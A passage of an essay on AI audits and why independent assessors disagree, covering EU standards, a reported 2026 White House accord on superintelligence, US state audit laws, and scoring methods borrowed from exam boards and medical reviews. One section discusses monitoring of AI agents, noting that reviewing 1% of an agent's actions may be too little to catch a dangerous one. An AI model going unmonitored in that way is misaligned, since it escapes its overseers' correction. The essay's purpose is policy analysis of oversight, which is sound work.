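The housing tool from earlier sections would probably fall into the second row if a European agency used it to decide who gets public assistance. Its supplier would then assess its own work. There would be no outside auditors to disagree with each other, but a regulator might later reach a different conclusion from the supplier's, perhaps after the agency had used the tool for years.

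The Act's requirements are very general, and the legal experts described earlier often disagreed about whether a system's documentation met them. The official standards could make assessments more consistent by stating which tests to run and what records to keep. If a developer followed a standard, its system would also be legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for this work. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. Under that proposal, the rules would apply to the listed uses by December 2027 and to AI in regulated products by August 2028.

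### What the White House Accord asks auditors to check

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has four layers of controls and audits. A wire report, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), quotes much of the text. In the first layer, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical threats, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that any problems get fixed.

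The third layer calls for an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Under the Accord, the external auditor tests only whether a control is "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer that means to review 1% of its AI agents' actions, and reliably does, passes this test even if 1% is far too little to catch a dangerous agent. A rival that tries to review every action and manages 90% would fall short of its intention while catching much more. Two auditors at the same company might well agree about either control, since they would only have to compare a plan with what happened, but their agreement wouldn't show which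 of the two companies was safer.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but the quoted text supports the narrower point that the Accord lacks these definitions. The Accord also doesn't specify a method for the external assessment, so companies could meet the requirement with anything from a week of interviews to a year of testing.

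Mascellino reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch self-regulation. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices, so audit criteria may follow, written by the companies under audit.

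### What the American states require

State legislators have gone further than the White House but have not yet adopted a common method. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose experts advised on several of these measures, summarises the 2026 laws.

| State | What the law does | Criteria or method for the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publication | Duties in the law, including a safety framework that each developer writes for itself |
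| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Asks a state agency to bring together working groups on standards for independent assessors, and sets up the registry of auditors | Still to come from the working groups |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Orders a study of how the state could license independent auditors | None yet; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |

Illinois requires a developer to publish a framework, update it every year and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from attack and governs itself internally. An auditor can therefore check specific promises, which is easier than judging safety in general. But developers differ greatly in how much they promise in their frameworks, as SaferAI's ratings showed. A developer that promises little could get a clean report while a more ambitious one gets a list of failures,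 even if both audits were equally good.

Illinois's rules on access and records could make its audits easier to check than New York's. If a developer keeps the evidence its first auditor saw, a regulator could later give the same evidence to a second auditor and compare their findings. New York's Comptroller could make this comparison only with public summaries.

California's working groups have the best opportunity to specify how auditors should gather and score evidence. This will be hard, partly because the interested parties disagree and partly because evaluations are hard to design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to design ones that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a state required a particular test too early, auditors might all get similar results from a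 test that measured the wrong thing. The working groups could reduce this risk by first standardising how auditors record their scope, access and evidence, and requiring particular tests only once there is evidence that those tests work.

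## What can raise agreement between assessors

New York City's staff had a workbook for judging whether companies complied with the hiring law, but they didn't use it. Even when people do follow a written procedure, two of them can apply it differently. Testing organisations have worked on this problem for decades because they need thousands of people to score exam essays the same way. Medical researchers have tested some of the same remedies.

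### Naming the evidence in advance

Auditors can avoid scoring different material by agreeing beforehand which records count for each criterion. Huang and colleagues did this for the security controls they scored. To check a project's policy on reporting vulnerabilities, the assessor may look only in a file called SECURITY.md. To check whether a project fixes the exact versions of the outside software it uses, the assessor may look in ten named files.

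Different evidence can lead to different results, as it probably did when Naik and colleagues gave AI judges different files on the same agents.

However, assessors with the same list of files can still disagree about what the files mean. The two human assessors in the security study worked from the same lists but agreed on only 60% of their scores. Their scores matched on both projects for fixed software versions but on neither for incident response, even though the incident response list has only three files. Some lists are also broad because they include a project's whole documentation folder.

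The main drawback of limiting assessors to a list of records is that good evidence outside the list doesn't count. A company that knows the list can also write documents to match it. Auditors could reduce the first problem by letting an assessor add a record to the list, as long as every other assessor then sees it too.

### Clearer anchors and worked examples

Rewording a rubric can raise agreement. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (Center for Assessment, 2020) gives an example in which a pupil originally had to give a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that "clearly support the argument" to earn a 3. The new version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement by up to 30% without making the scores less valid. The typical improvement may be smaller, and a short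 school answer is much simpler than an AI audit.

The same change would suit the Carnegie Mellon rubric, which could list every "critical aspect" of a monitoring plan, such as accuracy, data quality, differences between groups and complaints from users.

Examples can help where a list can't capture the difference between two scores. ETS, a large American test developer, describes in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) how it uses real responses whose scores several experts have agreed on. These examples cover every score and different styles of answer, and include odd cases that are hard to score. An audit programme could do the same with anonymised monitoring plans, including a hard case in which a supplier does all the monitoring.

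Companies would have to let the programme reuse their documents, which they may not want to do. Someone would also have to keep the collection current, because in AI a plan that deserved the top score two years ago might now be ordinary. ETS recommends regularly reviewing examples and removing outdated ones.

### Training, testing and monitoring assessors

*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes how ETS trains and tests essay scorers. They first study responses that already have scores and learn the reasons for each one. They then score practice responses and discuss any differences. Finally, each scorer rates a test set alone. Anyone who falls short of the required agreement gets more training and one more attempt, and anyone who fails twice can't score during that shift. Scorers take such a test again before each shift.

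Once scoring begins, supervisors keep checking the results in four ways.

| Check | How it works | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backscoring | A supervisor reviews a random sample of one person's scores | A misunderstanding by that person | The supervisor's own mistakes |
| Pre-scored responses | Responses with agreed scores appear among the ordinary ones, unmarked | Scores that differ from the experts' | Trouble with borderline cases, because experts choose clear examples |
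| Double scoring | Two people score the same response independently | Inconsistent use of the rubric, including on borderline cases | Mistakes that both people make |
| Trend scoring | Today's scorers rescore responses from an earlier year | Standards that have become stricter or more lenient | Mistakes that have been there from the start |

In one of ETS's case studies, experts have already scored every tenth response that scorers receive. Supervisors investigate if quadratic-weighted kappa falls below 0.80 between a scorer and the experts, or below 0.75 between two scorers. ETS stresses that no threshold suits every test.

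ETS also advises assigning responses to scorers at random, hiding information about the test taker, and limiting how many of one person's answers the same scorer sees. These measures reduce the halo effect. An audit firm could similarly remove the company's name from the evidence and have different people score monitoring and data quality. However, a famous developer's identity would be hard to hide, and splitting up the evidence would keep scorers from seeing how the parts of the system fit together.

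The best direct evidence on training comes from medicine, where reviewers judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* randomly assigned four inexperienced people to minimal or intensive training, then compared their judgements on 56 trials with those of two experienced reviewers. Across the parts of the assessment tool, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training. But with only two people in each group, one unusually careful person could have produced much of the difference.

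Training doesn't always lead separate teams to agree. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, the external reviewers practised on ten trials and met regularly to keep their standards aligned, yet they agreed poorly with reviewers from Cochrane, the organisation that developed the tool. A team that trains together may develop its own way of reading a rubric. If every audit firm trained its own staff, assessors within each firm could become more consistent with each other but still disagree with those at other firms, so the firms would need to share at least some training cases.

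Structured scoring also takes a lot of time. According to *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, a first assessment with one detailed medical tool can take seven hours, falling to three with practice, and agreeing on a final answer can take another 40 minutes. Training assessors would cost an audit firm far more per audit than it costs an exam board per answer, because the firm may examine only a few AI developers a year, while the board can mark thousands of answers to the same question.

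Auditors who use judge models still need reliable human scores. In ETS's experience, programs trained on human scores were nearly always too inaccurate to use if the human scorers' agreement with each other, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was below 0.60. A modern judge model may not need such training, but auditors need human scores to check it against. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) propose separate practices for collecting evidence that scores from generative AI are valid.

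### Rules for settling disagreements

Two assessors who score everything independently need a rule for settling disagreements. Huang and colleagues kept the lower score when the evidence stayed ambiguous. This rule is easy to apply and avoids crediting a safeguard that may not exist, but it pushes scores down.

If the two security assessors had always taken the lower of their two scores, the total for the two projects together would have been only 23, compared with their own totals of 28 and 31. The total for vLLM, one of the projects, would have fallen from 12 to 10.

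The reason is that the lower of two scores is more likely to contain a downward error. If the assessors' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the lower score will on average be too low by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\sigma$$

If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.50 points, taking the lower of two scores biases the result downward by 0.28 points. The bias grows with more assessors, reaching 0.58 points for the lowest of five scores. The lower of two scores does vary less than a single score, with a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 0.50, but the average of the two varies even less (0.35) and isn't biased.

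The rule also distorts comparisons between systems, because a system loses more points when its evidence is hard to interpret. The rule can still make sense if wrongly giving a safeguard credit would be much worse than wrongly denying it credit. In that case, the report should state that the scores are deliberately cautious and include the original scores.

Another option is to get a third score when the first two are far apart. In an ETS case study, a person and a program each score an essay, and a second person scores it if the two scores differ by more than one point. Averaging all three scores gave the most accurate and reliable results. ETS warns that dropping the score furthest from the other two is sometimes a bad idea, because the two closest scores may match by luck and the third may be right.

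Averaging scores doesn't suit a gate, which only tests whether a system meets a minimum. If two assessors disagree on a gate, a third could score it without seeing their scores, and the majority could decide. If each assessor is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, and the third assessor will be needed in only 32% of cases.

The rule for when to get a third score also matters. In the security study, getting one only when the first two scores differed by at least two points would have missed six of the seven disagreements between a 0 and a higher score. Such disagreements are the most likely to change the result.

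### More assessors or more teams?

Averaging more scores reduces independent errors, but the gain depends on whether the extra people collect their own evidence or only score what another team collected. Suppose real differences between systems have a variance of 1, differences in the evidence that teams collect add 0.5, and differences in how people score it add another 0.5. One team with one scorer has a reliability of 1/2 = 0.50. If four people score that team's evidence, the scoring variance falls to 0.125 and reliability rises to 1/1.625 = 0.62. If two teams each collect their own evidence and have one scorer each, both error variances halve and reliability rises to 1/1.5 = 0.67.

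In this example, two scorers in separate teams are better than four who share a folder of evidence. The separate teams would probably cost much more, since collecting evidence takes longer than scoring it. A sensible compromise would be to have several people score every audit and have a second team repeat a random sample of audits from the beginning.

### Publishing each assessor's scores

Publishing every assessor's scores shows where assessors differ and which criteria need better wording, though it doesn't directly make them agree. The security study published both assessors' scores, so anyone can recalculate its results under another rule, but they can't do this for the AI Safety Index. Assessors should record their scores before any discussion, since a published consensus can hide the original disagreement.

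Assessors who know their scores will be published may move them towards the scores they expect others to give. Companies could also pressure a strict assessor. Publishing the scores under code names would reduce both problems, though less on a small panel whose members are known.

### Accreditation and proficiency testing

An audit firm can adopt most of these remedies on its own, but customers can't easily tell whether it has. Accreditation is meant to solve this by having an official body check the auditors.

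ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. According to IEC (2025), following it helps certifiers to show "competence, consistency and reliability". The contents list from ISO/IEC (2025) includes auditors' knowledge, conflicts of interest, appeals and a binding annex on how long an audit should take. These rules could prevent some differences between auditors, such as one firm spending two days on an audit that takes another two weeks. But the list has no heading for testing whether two auditors reach the same finding, and the standard covers audits of a company's management system, not tests of its models.

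UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was working on accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers when the standard came out. In September 2025 it reported that seven certifiers were close to completing the process and 12 more had applied. It was also observing their audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. Observing an audit can reveal poor practice, but it doesn't show what a second auditor would have concluded.

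Proficiency testing would show this more directly. It is a formal version of the chemists' comparison mentioned earlier, in which an organiser also checks each laboratory's result against a reference value. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers of such tests. They often report a *z*-score:

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the reference value and $\sigma$ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score beyond 2 in either direction is usually a warning, and one beyond 3 calls for action.

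ISO/IEC 17043 isn't specific to AI, but an organiser could apply the idea to AI audits by sending ten audit firms the same folder on an invented company. If the reference total is 100 points and $\sigma$ is 5, a firm that awards 112 has a *z*-score of 2.4 and should find out why its total is so far from the reference. A harder test would give each firm access to the same working system and let it collect its own evidence. The organiser would regularly need new cases, because firms could learn the old ones. Experts would also have to agree on the right answers.

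### The British roadmap and an American proposal

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how the UK's technology department hoped to improve a market of more than 524 companies. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes the options the department considered: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, or accrediting whole firms.

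Certifying processes would probably raise agreement the most, because it would standardise what auditors do. However, certification can be too expensive for small firms, and a standard written now may soon be out of date. The roadmap suggested that it might be too early for a regulated professional body.

A consortium chaired by BCS, a professional body for computing, began work on part of the plan in June 2026. In its first year it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need, and map the information they need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Professional certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. None of the first-year tasks tests whether auditors agree, although the work on skills could lead to such a test.

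The American plan is still a proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. A verdict could still depend on which auditor a company got, as it could under Anthropic's plan to assign evaluators.

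A clearinghouse would be well placed to measure how often this happens. It could assign two auditors to a random 5% of jobs without telling either about the other's findings, then publish how often their verdicts differed. The fees would have to cover the extra work. If joining were voluntary, the results might not apply to companies that stayed out.

### The case against tighter rules

Auditors can agree more when they check less, but they may then miss important problems. Suppose a rule gives the housing tool full marks for monitoring if the agency checks its accuracy every month. Any two auditors could agree on that by looking at the dates of the reports. But if the agency allocates most of its homes in a single week each year, a monthly check could find an error only after those homes are allocated. An auditor with more freedom might notice this, but one who followed the rule would still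 give full marks.

Fixed questions can also miss things their writers didn't foresee. When Kim and colleagues first tried their framework on a system, they found gaps in the questions for certain roles and stages. Rules that auditors can't change would have left those gaps in place. Companies would also learn what earns points and might work on that instead of on reducing harm.

Exam boards have faced the same choice, and they standardise how people score essays instead of removing the questions that need judgement. They could get nearly perfect agreement by using only multiple-choice questions, which a machine can mark. According to McClellan, they keep essays, despite the cost and delay, because multiple-choice questions don't measure some important skills well.

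Audits could follow that example. A precise rule can include context, such as whether the agency checks the tool early enough to correct an error before it allocates homes. The auditor would record the dates of the last check and the next allocation. Auditors could also have a separate, unscored section for serious problems outside the rubric, so that standard scoring wouldn't stop them from reporting these.

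Auditors may use their freedom to apply different personal standards rather than to consider context. The revised school rubric shows that clearer rules can raise agreement without reducing validity, at least for short answers. This would need testing for whole AI systems, where much more depends on context.

### A trial that could settle it

*Inter-rater reliability and concurrent validity of ROBINS-I*, a plan for a medical study, is a useful starting point for testing audit rules. Reviewers apply ROBINS-I first with only the public guidance, then with extra training and tailored instructions, and the researchers measure agreement, validity and time separately. But reviewers may improve in the second round because they have had practice, so a trial of audit rules should randomly assign each assessor to one set of rules.

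A study could, for example, have 40 assessors each examine 18 AI systems whose faults are already known. Six systems would have a fault that the rubric names, such as having no accuracy checks. Six would have a fault that depends on context, such as accuracy checks that come too late. The other six would have no faults, to test for false alarms. All the assessors would get the same evidence, but half would use broad criteria and half would use detailed rules.

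The assessors with detailed rules will agree more whether the objection or the reply is right. They will find fewer of the faults that depend on context if the objection is right, and at least as many if the reply is right. Each group would make 120 judgements on each kind of fault. That should be roughly enough to distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 50%, which takes about 93 judgements per group if they are independent. Judgements by the same person aren't fully independent, so a larger trial would be safer.

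People who know the planted faults, but didn't write either set of rules, should decide the right answers. If the people who wrote the detailed rules decided, they could count whatever those rules produce as correct. In a second stage, teams could collect their own evidence, because auditors with broad criteria might find the late checks only if they could ask when the agency allocates its homes.
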